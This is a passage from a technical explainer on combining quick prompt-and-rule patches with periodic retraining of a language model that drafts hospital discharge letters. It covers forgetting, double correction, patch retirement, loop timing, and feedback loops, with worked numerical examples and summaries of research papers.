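A hospital could also combine the methods, using preference pairs for most corrections and self-distillation for objections that came without an edit. It would then need to test each part separately to tell which one caused a regression.

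### Limiting what the model forgets

*Replay* mixes examples of older tasks into the new training data, as McClelland and colleagues did when they taught their network about penguins. The hospital could add four older examples for each correction, which would take five times as much training compute. Good candidates are referral, clinic and discharge letters that doctors signed without changes. The hospital should filter these too, because an old letter with an undetected allergy error would train the model to make the mistake that the new corrections are meant to remove.

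The hospital probably can't replay the model's original training data, because the developer keeps it, but the hospital can train the new version to match the old one's answers on general requests. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a repair of this kind, in which a fine-tuned model learned again from the original model. This restored some but not all of the lost abilities.

*Small adapters* limit how many parameters training can change. LoRA, the most widely used kind, leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses $W_0 + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 parameters to train, 0.8% of the matrix's 16.8 million. The hospital can remove the adapter to get the old model back, and keep separate adapters for separate departments. But a small change in the parameters can still change behaviour a lot, as LoRA's heavy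 losses in *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* showed.

*A penalty for moving away from the old model* makes training weigh each improvement against the distance it requires. In the form that Misra and colleagues use, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[c(x,y)\right] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right),$$

where $c$ is the cost of an output, such as the amount of editing it needs. The best possible model under this rule gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the old model omits the rash in 90% of drafts, an omission costs 1 and a correct line costs 0. With $\beta = 1$, the retrained model would still omit the rash 77% of the time. With $\beta = 0.25$ the figure is 14%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is below 0.1%. A penalty strong enough to prevent all forgetting would prevent the correction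 as well.

The penalty also covers only the requests used in training. If those are all discharge letters, the model can drift on referral letters without being penalized, so the hospital should include other requests when it calculates the distance. A penalty may not be the main reason some methods forget less. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that attributed reinforcement learning's good retention mostly to how rewards guide the updates, not to an explicit penalty.

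After training, *merging* can undo part of the damage. Wang and colleagues kept only the 16 strongest directions of change in each weight matrix and applied them at half strength. The merged model kept about three-quarters of the gain in competition mathematics and recovered about two-thirds of the loss on logic puzzles. The hospital could try several strengths in an afternoon, since merging requires no further training. Wang and colleagues tested merging on one round of mathematics training, so it may work less well after a year of monthly updates.

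### Batch size and when to retrain

A training batch is the set of examples used for one update of the model's parameters. Cursor needs large batches because user reactions are noisy and give little information about which part of the output was good. A corrected letter is much more informative, so a hospital can use smaller batches, but these can miss rare errors. If 40 of the 2,000 corrections concern penicillin, a random batch of 32 has a 52% chance of containing none of them. A batch of 256 would contain about five, but one pass through the data would then give only eight updates. The hospital can avoid this trade-off by including some severe cases in every batch.

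The number of corrections to collect before retraining is less clear. Cursor retrains on a fixed cycle, Weber and Taneja don't specify their thresholds, and none of the experiments above compares different triggers. The total number of corrections would be a bad trigger because common errors would dominate it. Suppose the hospital gathers 600 usable corrections a month and wants 70 examples of an error, 50 for training and 20 for testing. An error that makes up 10% of corrections reaches 70 examples in about five weeks, while one that makes up 0.5% takes almost two years.

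The hospital should therefore count each type of error separately and start retraining when a few important types have enough examples. For a rare and dangerous error, it can ask specialists to write more cases, or keep using an output rule and not expect retraining to help. A severe error shouldn't trigger an emergency retraining, since a rule can stop it the same day.

Waiting has a drawback too, because some of the 2,000 corrections will concern mistakes that the current model no longer makes. Song and Zheng point out that scoring an old output again updates the judgement but not the output, which still shows an earlier model's mistakes. Before each training run, the hospital can send the old requests to the current model, drop the cases it now gets right several times in a row, and use its new drafts as the rejected versions for the rest. The signed letters remain valid as long as medical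 practice hasn't changed.

The hospital also has to choose which model to start each run from. If it continues from the last release, it needs to train only on the new corrections, but small losses can build up from run to run, as they did in Wang and colleagues' sequence. If it starts from the original model and uses every correction so far, the losses don't build up in this way. Only this second option lets the hospital take back a single bad correction after training on it, by leaving that correction out of the next run. With equal monthly collections, a year of runs would process 78 months' worth of corrections instead of 12, which is manageable for a few thousand letters.

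## Moving a correction from the fast loop into the retrained model

When the hospital releases a retrained model, the patches it wrote for the old model are still active. Some may now do harm, and others may have kept the model from learning what it needed. Both problems are easier to see in a forecast than in a letter, because a forecast's errors are numbers. Suppose the hospital's system also predicts how long patients will stay, and it forecasts 62 hours for a group whose true average is 72.

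### Masking and double correction

The hospital writes a patch that adds 9 hours, so the served forecast is 71 hours. A month later it retrains the model on the difference between the served forecasts and the actual stays. That difference is 1 hour, so the model learns to add 1. The raw forecast is now 63 hours and the served forecast is 72, which matches the actual stays. But the patch hid 9 of the 10 hours of error from training, so the forecast will drop to 63 if anybody removes the patch.

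Now suppose the patch adds all 10 hours and the hospital trains on the raw forecasts instead. Retraining may not remove the whole error, so say it raises the model's raw forecast by 8 hours, to 70. With the old patch still in place, the served forecast is 80, which is 8 hours too high. This is *double correction*, in which the patch still applies a correction the model has already learned. If the hospital cuts the patch from 10 hours to 2, the served forecast stays at 72.

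In general, if the raw forecast is $e$ hours too low, the patch adds $p$ hours and retraining adds $a$, then

$$\text{served error} = p + a - e.$$

Before retraining, the error was $p - e$, so reducing the patch by $a$ leaves the served forecast unchanged. The hospital can measure $a$ by running the old and new models on the same patients with no patches active.

The hospital should measure $a$ separately for different groups. Suppose the model absorbed 12 hours for surgical patients and 4 for medical patients, and the two groups are the same size. The average is 8, so the hospital cuts the patch to 2 hours. Surgical forecasts are then 4 hours too high and medical ones 4 hours too low, even though the average forecast is correct.

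Text patches don't add up as predictably. Telling a retrained model to check the nursing notes does no harm if it already checks them. But an instruction to make letters a third shorter can shorten them too much, because it describes a change rather than a target. If the old model wrote 400 words, the instruction cut that to about 267. Once the new model writes 267 words without the instruction, applying it again could cut the letter to about 178. Telling the model to "aim for about 270 words" avoids the problem.

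Masking affects letters as well as forecasts. While the allergy instruction is active, doctors receive drafts with a correct allergy line and have no reason to edit it. If the hospital trains only on newly corrected letters, the data will contain no allergy corrections. Preference training doesn't help, because the served draft and the signed letter have the same allergy line. If the hospital's correction records include raw outputs, it can recover the correction by pairing a raw draft that omits the rash with the signed letter.

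### Keeping a patch or absorbing it

The hospital can train the model to work with its patches and keep them, or train the model to do without them and retire them. The difference lies in what the model receives during training. To keep the patches, training raises the probability of the signed letter $y'$ when the prompt contains both the request $x$ and the patches $\phi$:

$$\text{keep: } \max_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x, \phi) \qquad\qquad \text{absorb: } \max_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x, \varnothing)$$

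To train the patches into the model, the hospital removes them from the prompt and has the model learn to write the same letter without them.

A model retrained on a correction needs a shorter prompt and doesn't depend on retrieval finding the right patch. But if the hospital changes its preferred antibiotic, a model trained on the old preference will need a new patch to counteract it. The hospital should therefore train the model on stable, general lessons, such as checking the nursing notes, and keep as patches anything temporary or local and any facts missing from the notes.

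Either design can fail if the hospital handles the patches the way the other design requires. Errors return if it removes patches that the model has learned to rely on, and the same error may be corrected twice if it keeps patches that the model has already absorbed.

### Fast-Slow Training

Tiwari and colleagues kept the patches. Their method, Fast-Slow Training, alternates between improving prompts and updating parameters. In each cycle, a prompt optimiser called GEPA tries candidate prompts on the current model. A separate frozen model reads the failed attempts and proposes edits, and GEPA keeps four or eight prompts that do well on different kinds of problem. Reinforcement learning then updates the current model's parameters for six steps. For each problem, that model makes the same number of attempts with each prompt, and training compares all these attempts with one another.

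The main tests covered predicting what a Python function returns (CodeIO), competition-style mathematics (Polaris) and writing search queries to check claims that draw on several Wikipedia articles (HoVer-hard). Fast-Slow Training needed 3 times fewer steps than reinforcement learning alone to match its best score on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, and 1.4 times fewer on mathematics. However, each step took longer. On CodeIO, a step took 329 seconds instead of 163, so reaching that score took about a third less time.

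The gains in final accuracy were smaller. The table gives scores on held-out problems.

| Training method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| Prompt optimisation alone | 30.2% | 10.1% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| Prompt optimised once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| Fast-Slow Training | 43.7% | 22.9% |

Optimising a prompt once and then training with it was no better than training without it, even when that single round of optimisation used as much computation as Fast-Slow Training uses over a whole run. The benefit came from revising the prompts while the parameters were changing.

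The method also kept the model closer to the base model, with up to 70% less divergence at the same score than reinforcement learning alone. This made further learning easier. When a model had been trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone, its HoVer-hard score fell to almost zero and stayed there through 400 steps of training on that task. After Fast-Slow Training, a model learned the task about as well as a fresh one. Divergence wasn't lower on mathematics itself, where Tiwari and colleagues had used a base model that followed instructions less well. A hospital whose model often ignores its patches might not see this benefit.

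The experiments also show how much a model can come to depend on its patches. On CodeIO, the model trained with Fast-Slow Training scored 43.1% with its prompt and 25.1% without it, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 38.1% with no special prompt. A hospital that used this method and then deleted the prompt would have been better off without the fast loop. On HoVer-hard, the trained model scored 21.2% with its own prompt, 17.9% with a prompt optimised for the base model and 11.6% with neither. An instruction that worked well with last month's model may therefore need rewording for this month's model. On mathematics, almost all of the gain was in the parameters, so removing the prompt would have lowered the score only slightly. The hospital can't tell in advance from the training procedure which of these cases applies, so it has to test.

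Tiwari and colleagues also tried to absorb the prompt into the model's weights through self-distillation, giving the prompt only to the teacher. On HoVer-hard, the resulting model did better than the prompt alone had, but levelled off well below Fast-Slow Training. Absorbing a prompt may therefore achieve less than training with it. It isn't clear whether revising the prompt every six training steps would make sense with a few hundred human corrections a month instead of automatic rewards.

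### MetaClaw

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs both loops around an AI agent while it works for a user. The fast loop takes effect immediately. When the agent fails at a task, a language model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short instruction, such as "always create a backup before modifying a file". The instruction goes into a library, and software adds the most relevant instructions to the prompt for each later task.

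MetaClaw's slow loop trains a LoRA adapter with reinforcement learning. A separate model, called a process reward model, scores the agent's attempts. Switching to new parameters briefly interrupts the agent, so MetaClaw trains only when the user is likely to be away: during set sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or during a meeting in the user's calendar. If the user comes back, training pauses and resumes later.

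#### Why MetaClaw discards old data

Suppose the agent overwrites a file without a backup and gets a low score, and the system then stores an instruction about backups. Training on that attempt later would penalise the model's parameters for a failure that the instruction already prevents. Xia and colleagues therefore label each attempt with the version of the instruction library active at the time. When the library changes, the system clears the training buffer of all attempts made under earlier versions.

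Discarding failures recorded before a new instruction was added makes sense if the instruction is going to stay. For a hospital that wants to train its corrections into the model, this rule would discard the most useful evidence, because the old failures show what the model does without the instruction. The published algorithm goes further and sends every failed attempt to the instruction writer, so only the remaining attempts reach the training buffer. A failure that no instruction can fix might then contribute nothing to either loop.

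The paper is also inconsistent about older data. Its training equation averages over attempts from the current library version and earlier ones, each paired with the instructions in force at the time. But the buffer-clearing rule would delete all attempts from earlier versions before training starts. Under that rule, a hospital that wrote 5,000 letters a month and added a patch every day would never have more than about 170 letters in the buffer. If it followed the equation, it could use many more, although some would reflect outdated instructions. A compromise would be to delete only the letters that the new patch would have affected, so a patch about blood thinners wouldn't remove letters for patients who take none.

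#### What instructions and retraining each added

Xia and colleagues tested the system on 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays. Some questions were multiple-choice, and others required the agent to create or edit files, which software checked. In the first part of the benchmark, each question came with the result of the previous one as feedback. Accuracy is the average score per question, and completion is the share of file tasks that passed every check.

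| Model and method | Part 1 accuracy | Part 1 completion | Part 2 accuracy | Part 2 completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no adaptation | 41.1% | 14.7% | 44.9% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.2, instructions | 44.0% | 17.1% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5, no adaptation | 21.4% | 2.0% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5, instructions | 28.3% | 2.0% | 26.9% | 33.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5, instructions and retraining | 40.6% | 16.5% | 39.6% | 51.9% |

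On the first part, instructions raised Kimi-K2.5's accuracy by 6.9 points but didn't help it finish more of the file tasks. Adding retraining raised accuracy by another 12.3 points and brought completion to 16.5%. According to the paper, instructions left completion unchanged for both models, but in its results GPT-5.2's completion rose from 14.7% to 17.1%.

One task asked for a deployment record with four fields. Kimi-K2.5 had an instruction on how to write the time but still left out the list of changes. After retraining, it included all four fields. This suggests that instructions can supply a missing rule but don't make a model carry out every step reliably. That would fit a case where the model follows an allergy instruction in most letters but not in a few.

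The second part was easier to improve with instructions because its 11 daily file tasks mostly involved following conventions such as date formats. Kimi-K2.5 with both loops completed about one of these tasks a day over the first four days and all 11 on days 12 and 14. But retraining slightly lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions as the model shifted toward file work. Every version of both models did badly on the hardest days of the first part.

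The experiment didn't test retraining alone. Retraining might have produced most of the improvement without any instructions, or it might have worked only because the instructions led to better attempts to learn from. Xia and colleagues also didn't test the retrained model with its instructions switched off, and their library only grows, so the results don't show whether any instruction had become unnecessary. The workdays were also simulated, and software produced the feedback.

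### Running both loops on human corrections

Most evidence on people's corrections comes from robots. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) studied 35 people, none of them engineers or researchers, who taught mostly simulated robots by typing to them. A language model, PaLM 2-S, turned each message into code that controlled the robot. If the result was wrong, the user could type a correction, up to seven times before the session counted as a failure. The corrections changed the robot's behaviour within the session. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 299 successful sessions, and the users taught the robots again without knowing which version they were using.

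One study compared two kinds of fine-tuning. The first trained the model to go straight to the code that had eventually worked. The second trained it to predict the rest of the session, including what the user would type next. Before each reply, this second model generated eight possible continuations of the session, selected the shortest one that ended in success, and used the first piece of code from it. A third version left the model unchanged and added similar past sessions to the prompt.

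On tasks that weren't in the training data, the results were as follows. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Success on first attempt | Success after corrections | First-attempt failures that corrections fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 39.4% | 27% |
| Original with retrieved sessions | 27.9% | 51.9% | 33% |
| Trained on final code | 41.7% | 59.4% | 31% |
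| Trained on whole sessions | 34.8% | 66.3% | 48% |

Training on whole sessions also reduced the average number of messages in a successful session from 2.4 to 1.9. Training on the final code produced the best first attempts, but training on whole sessions made the model much better at using corrections. So a slow loop can make the fast loop more effective. Most hospitals would probably train on signed letters, which correspond to the final code. A hospital that instead trained on the whole exchange, including the draft, the doctor's objection and the model's revision, might get a model that responds better to the next objection.

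Liang and colleagues also found a use for corrections from less skilled teachers. They labelled the ten best users' sessions during training, then ran the model as though one of those users were typing. In tests on two kinds of robot, removing the labels lowered the success of the model trained on whole sessions by 10.5 points on new tasks, and training only on the ten best users' sessions lowered it by 21.7 points. A hospital could similarly train on every reviewer's corrections and label those from its most careful reviewers.

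This is the closest available test of both loops on real human corrections, but it didn't combine the fine-tuned model with retrieval, so it doesn't show whether a lasting correction memory would still help after retraining. Users also judged success themselves, and nearly all the sessions took place in simulation. On eight tasks with real robots, the model trained on whole sessions raised average success from 53.8% to 75%, but each model had only four or five attempts per task.

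#### Robots corrected by speech

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, used spoken corrections on a real two-armed robot. Every few seconds, one model chose an instruction in ordinary language, such as "pick up the sponge", and another turned it into movements. A spoken correction, such as "move a bit to the left", temporarily replaced the chosen instruction. The system recorded each correction with the camera images from that moment. The researchers later fine-tuned the model that chose the instructions on both the corrections and the original data, and left the movement model unchanged.

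The tasks were packing a bag, making trail mix and cleaning a plate, with 20 trials for each evaluation. Live corrections raised success rates at individual stages of the tasks by 15 to 50 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the gains were 15 to 45 points without live corrections. The retrained model had learned to correct itself, for example by instructing the robot to open its gripper wider before trying again. A gain of 15 points is only three more successes in 20 trials, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

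In this design, each spoken correction ends when the person stops intervening, so no patch remains after retraining and double correction can't easily occur. The system also saves each correction with the situation that prompted it, so masking isn't a problem either. Until the next retraining, however, the person has to repeat the correction whenever the robot repeats the mistake.

Shi and colleagues also had to keep mistakes out of the training data. Human operators demonstrating the tasks sometimes made an error and then recovered, and a model trained on the whole sequence might learn the error along with the recovery. The operators pressed a pedal when they began a correction, so the researchers could remove the segment just before each correction.

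More recent work has automated the person's role. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied robots in simulated kitchens that could perform single steps but often stalled partway through a longer task. A model that could see the robot's camera images coached the robot by naming the next step, such as "turn on the front right burner of the stove". The researchers kept only the successful attempts, replaced the coach's instructions with the original task instruction and fine-tuned the robot's model on them. This is the "absorb" design, since the model learned to produce the coached behaviour without the coach.

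With no coach present, the robot completed 47.4% of long tasks before training and 56.8% afterwards. It completed 59.3% when the training data came from a coach with direct access to the simulator's state. Fine-tuning on the robot's own successes reached only 51.9%, and fine-tuning on more human demonstrations reached 49.4%.

Leaving the coach on without retraining lowered success to 41.9%, even though the coach rescued 28.7% of the attempts that the robot would have failed alone. Those rescues should have added about 15 percentage points, so the drop implies that the robot failed about 43% of the tasks it had previously completed, although some of those failures may be chance variation between attempts. A patch can therefore fix many errors and still do more harm than good, but its successes can be useful training data if the failures are removed. Tao and colleagues could select successes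 automatically because the simulator checked whether the task was complete, whereas a hospital would need doctors to select the successful letters.

Other recent systems take corrections from people but keep the patch. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh and Tokekar, 2026) adds a small trained module to a frozen robot model. People's corrections determine when the module acts and which kinds of adjustment it tries, and a task reward determines the final movement. Average success on three precision tasks with a real robot rose from 33.3% to 75.0%. *FlowCorrect* (2026) uses small human nudges to train a similar module, and reports much better results on difficult cases in four real-robot tasks. Both modules adjust the frozen model's behaviour, much as the length-of-stay patch adjusts a forecast, so they could overshoot in the same way if somebody later retrained the model on the same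 corrections.

*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) tests whether stored corrections carry over to a new task. Participants correct a robot in ordinary language as it places a cup upright on a table, and the system writes each correction into a skill file. In some conditions, the robot uses the same file when it places a box upright on a shelf. The design separates the effect of live corrections from that of stored ones, the comparison missing from Liang and colleagues' study. However, the corrections change only the skill file.

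Benchmarks for AI agents have a similar gap. *Continual Learning Exam* tests 17 systems, all with frozen parameters. Giving them feedback and a chance to revise raised their assignment completion rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points. To settle the question for discharge letters, researchers would have to give the same corrections from doctors to four systems: one with no adaptation, one with only the fast loop, one with only the slow loop, and one with both.

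### Retiring patches after retraining

Until such a study exists, the hospital can find out which patches its own model still needs. It should run the retrained model on the same requests with each patch on and off, and compare the results with the old model's. The requests should include each patch's stored test cases and a sample of ordinary letters.

| Result with the new model | Likely explanation | What to do |
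|---|---|---|
| Equally good with the patch on or off | The model has absorbed the correction | Retire the patch |
| Better with the patch on | The model has absorbed little or only part of it | Keep the patch, or reduce it if it is a number |
| Better with the patch off | Double correction, or a patch that no longer suits the model | Remove or rewrite the patch |
| Worse than the old model either way | Retraining has caused a regression | Find the cause before releasing the model |

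When two patches prevent the same error, testing them one at a time can make both appear redundant. Suppose one instruction tells the model to check the nursing notes for allergies and another tells it to look for any recorded drug reaction. Removing either has no effect because the other still works, but if the hospital removes both, the letter omits the rash again. The hospital should therefore test all the planned removals together. With hundreds of patches, it may be quicker to turn them all off, see which errors return and restore only the patches that prevent them.

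A small test can't show that a patch for a rare, severe error is redundant. If the new model makes no errors in 20 cases without the patch, its true error rate on such cases could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 different cases without an error. The hospital is unlikely to have 300 real examples of a particular drug interaction, so a pharmacist would have to write some. If nobody has time to write them, the hospital should keep the patch.

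When a patch passes, the hospital can switch it off for a fraction of letters before retiring it. It should archive the patch with its scope, test cases and the version of the model that made it unnecessary, so that somebody can restore it within minutes if the error returns. Output rules can stay on without affecting the letters. For example, the rule that holds letters with a suspicious allergy line could instead record each match for the pharmacist, and a rise in matches would show that the error had come back. For an error that could kill a patient, it is safer to leave the rule fully active, because it adds little work when the model is right.

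The hospital also has to watch for long enough. Suppose an error would appear in one letter in 2,000 without the patch, and doctors catch 70% of such errors. With 5,000 letters a month, they would correct fewer than two a month on average, and the chance of no corrections in the first month would be 17%. Over three months that chance falls to about 0.5%, so three months without a correction is much better evidence than one.

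If the new model causes an unrelated problem and the hospital rolls back to the old one, the old model will need its retired patches again. Restoring old patches under a new model can apply the same correction twice. The hospital should therefore save each model with the patches it was tested with and restore them together.

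## Choosing how fast each loop runs

Removing a patch after a release prevents one double correction, but the hospital can still overcorrect repeatedly if both loops keep responding to the same error at about the same speed.

Take the length-of-stay forecasts that are 10 hours too low. Once a month, the hospital changes the patch to remove a share $f$ of the error in the served forecasts. At the same time, it retrains the model to remove a share $\eta$ of that same error. The two changes add up, so each month

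$$\text{new error} = (1 - f - \eta) \times \text{old error}.$$

With $f = 0.9$ and no retraining, the error falls from 10 hours to 1 after one month and 0.1 after two. Retraining alone with $\eta = 0.9$ does equally well. With both, the error is multiplied by −0.8 each month and goes 10, −8, 6.4, −5.1, where negative means the forecasts are too high. The forecasts keep overshooting because each loop corrects 90% of the same error without accounting for the other's change.

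### Letting the fast loop settle first

The hospital can avoid this by adjusting the patch daily and retraining monthly. If each daily adjustment removes half of the remaining error, less than 1% remains after a week. The patch is then about 10 hours, which is close to the full error in the raw forecasts. On the first day it was only 5 hours, and retraining on that figure would have corrected only half of the error. After retraining, the hospital reduces the patch by the amount the model has learned to correct, then lets the fast loop run for another week before measuring anything.

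Training should also wait until text patches stop changing. If a pharmacist rewords the allergy instruction three times in its first week, some of that week's corrections will address mistakes that the earlier wordings caused. Training on those corrections would teach the model to compensate for instructions that no longer exist.

A numerical patch keeps fluctuating because patients differ. If 20 patients go home each day and their stays vary with a standard deviation of 48 hours, chance alone shifts one day's average error by about 11 hours. A patch that removes half of the apparent error each day will fluctuate by about 6 hours. Removing only a tenth each day cuts the fluctuation to about 2.5 hours, but takes 22 days to remove 90% of a real error. The hospital can keep the quicker patch and average its size over four weeks before retraining, which leaves an uncertainty of about 2 hours.

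### The theory of two timescales

Vivek Borkar worked out the mathematics of this arrangement in *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (1997). Stochastic approximation means adjusting a quantity in small steps on the basis of noisy measurements. Borkar studied two quantities that affect each other:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + a_n\left[h(x_n, y_n) + \text{noise}\right], \qquad y_{n+1} = y_n + b_n\left[g(x_n, y_n) + \text{noise}\right].$$

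In the hospital's case, $x$ would be the patch and $y$ the model. The functions $h$ and $g$ give the direction of each change, and $a_n$ and $b_n$ set its size. Both step sizes shrink over time, but $b_n$ shrinks faster, so $b_n/a_n$ approaches zero. The model then changes so little between patch adjustments that the patch can settle as if the model were fixed, and the model can change as if the patch had already settled. If the patch has one settled value for each possible model, and the model settles when the patch is always at that value, both converge.

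The proof needs several assumptions that a deployed language model breaks.

| Assumption | What happens in deployment |
|---|---|
| Steps shrink toward zero | Every patch and every release is a change of some size, and organisations keep making them |
| The goal stays the same | Drugs, guidelines and patients change |
| The fast part has one settled state for each model | Several wordings may work equally well, or two authors may keep overruling each other |
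| A small change has a proportionately small effect | One reworded sentence can alter many letters |
| Errors in the measurements average out | Reviewers miss some kinds of error more than others, month after month |
| Each update responds to the current state | Many corrections concern an earlier version of the model |

Borkar's theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the hospital's system, but it does suggest that the ratio between the two speeds matters more than either speed alone. A company that retrains every five hours, as Cursor does, would need patches that settle within about an hour, while a hospital that retrains every quarter can use patches that take weeks to settle.

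### How old corrections cause overshoot

The last assumption in the table is the easiest to break by accident. Collecting, filtering, training and testing take time, so while version 5 writes letters, the hospital may be building version 6 from corrections of version 4. Let $e(k)$ be the error of version $k$. If each retraining starts from the current version and removes a share $\eta$ of the error measured one version earlier, then

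$$e(k+1) = e(k) - \eta\, e(k-1).$$

To see how the error behaves, try a solution of the form $e(k) = z^k$. This gives $z^2 - z + \eta = 0$, so

$$z = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4\eta}}{2}.$$

Up to $\eta = 1/4$, both values of $z$ are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error dies away without oscillating. Above 1/4, the number under the square root is negative, so the error swings between positive and negative. Each retraining multiplies the size of the swings by $\sqrt{\eta}$, so they shrink if $\eta$ is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. At exactly 1, they repeat every six retrainings.

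| Share removed, $\eta$ | Hours too low in successive versions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 10, 10, 7.5, 5, 3.1 | Dies away without overshoot |
| 1/2 | 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25, 0 | Overshoots, then dies away |
| 1 | 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 | Cycles indefinitely |
| 1.2 | 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2, 19.1 | Grows |

With up-to-date measurements, $\eta = 1$ would have removed the whole error in a single retraining. Older data leaves even less room. The same calculation for longer delays gives these limits:

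| Age of the measurements | No oscillation up to | Swings die out below | Cycle length at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | 0.25 | 1 | 6 retrainings |
| Two versions | 0.15 | 0.62 | 10 retrainings |
| Three versions | 0.11 | 0.45 | 14 retrainings |

The equation is an illustration and doesn't model any product. A language model makes many kinds of error that affect one another, and nobody knows $\eta$ before a retraining run. An omission also can't become negative the way a forecasting error can. When a model overshoots in correcting omitted allergies, it instead starts recording allergies that patients don't have.

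Overshoot also depends on whether the old data gives the model a target or a direction to move in. An actual stay of 72 hours is a target, so training on it again still pulls the forecast toward 72. A correction such as "ten hours too low" is a direction, and applying it after the model has already adjusted pushes the forecast too far. Signed letters are mostly targets, while complaints such as "too long" and rewards in reinforcement learning are directions. Preference pairs are partly directions because they keep pushing the model away from the rejected draft. Checking old cases against the current model before a training run therefore matters most for complaints.

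### When a model's outputs become its training data

Loops can also become unstable when the model changes the evidence that people later use to retrain it. Suppose the model drafts a discharge letter that wrongly says "no known drug allergies", and a busy doctor signs it. The hospital may train the next model on that letter. The letter also goes into the patient's records, where the model will find its own mistake recorded as fact at the next admission.

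Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. Each retraining then finds the best parameters for the data that the previous model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z; \theta),$$

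where $Z$ is an example and $\ell$ the loss. If retraining returns the same parameters, the model is *performatively stable*. Retraining converges to such a point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most the data can shift per unit change in the parameters. The loss must curve upward by at least $\gamma$ in every direction (strong convexity), and $\beta$ limits how sharply its slope can change.

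For example, if staff plan around the forecasts, longer forecasts will lead to longer stays. Suppose the average stay is 36 hours plus half the forecast. A forecast of 62 hours then leads to an average stay of 67. The next model forecasts 67, which leads to an average stay of 69.5, and the forecasts eventually converge to 72. With squared error, $\gamma$ equals $\beta$, so retraining converges whenever the influence $\varepsilon$ is below 1, and here it is 0.5. If stays were always the forecast plus 2 hours, the influence would be 1 and each retraining would add 2 hours to the forecast, so it would never converge.

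A stable model is not necessarily a good one. The forecast of 72 hours would be accurate even if the patients were medically ready to leave after 60. Minimizing error isn't a safe goal either. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. The model with the lowest error makes stronger predictions than the stable model, and these make the coin more predictable.

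The condition is hard to apply to a language model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the assumptions fails, and the loss of a large neural network is not convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes the convexity assumption but needs a stronger assumption about how the data responds to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) is more helpful in practice. It loosens the condition to $\varepsilon < \gamma/((1-\alpha)\beta)$ if at least a share $\alpha$ of the data is always independent of the model. The limit on $\varepsilon$ doubles if half of the data is independent, but rises by only 5% if doctors write just one letter in 20 without a draft.

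#### Labels from earlier models

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, tested a narrower kind of feedback on neural networks. In each round they added $m$ examples with human labels and $k$ examples that the current model had labelled, then retrained on everything collected so far. They also proved a limit. If training adds at most $\delta$ to a bias in the data, the total bias that accumulates stays below

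$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta,$$

however many rounds follow. When models label 80% of the new examples, that is $5\delta$.

Their experiments ranged from almost no drift to nearly complete bias. In one set of small images, half showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the labels, the share it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and accuracy had improved because the dataset had grown. In photographs of activities such as cooking, people had labelled about 70% of the subjects female in the categories studied, but the first model already predicted 90%. After 16 rounds, the model predicted female for 97% of subjects when it supplied most of the labels and 95% when it supplied half.

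The third experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, to complete sentences. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. When the model picked words at random from the likely ones, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 and exceeded the theoretical limit.

They explain the difference with photographs of healthcare workers who could be either doctors or nurses. If two-thirds of the training labels are "nurse", a model that always picks the likelier label will label all of these workers nurses, making the next training set more one-sided. A model that picks "nurse" two-thirds of the time preserves the original proportion. The hospital can't apply this directly, because an allergy line shouldn't vary at random, but it can avoid training on unreviewed drafts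 that were all generated by picking the model's most probable output.

For discharge letters, $m$ would be the letters that doctors check and $k$ those they sign unread. If doctors check 80% of the letters, the limit is $1.25\delta$, compared with $5\delta$ if they check 20%. The drift could exceed this limit, because the theorem assumes that people label fresh examples independently, while doctors start from the model's draft.

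#### Simulated clinical feedback

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the effect in intensive care. They trained models to predict death using records of about 31,000 stays, roughly 10% of which ended in death. When a model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the simulated clinician trusted it, the researchers changed the outcome to death, because a clinician who believed the prediction might replace treatment with palliative care.

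The false positive rate, the share of survivors the model predicted would die, rose with each update. AUC, the usual summary score, stayed level because it measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and the ranking barely changed even though more patients fell on the wrong side of the cut-off. In a separate test that followed the records year by year, a model that was never updated had a better AUC than one updated on the altered outcomes. With unaltered outcomes, updating was clearly better.

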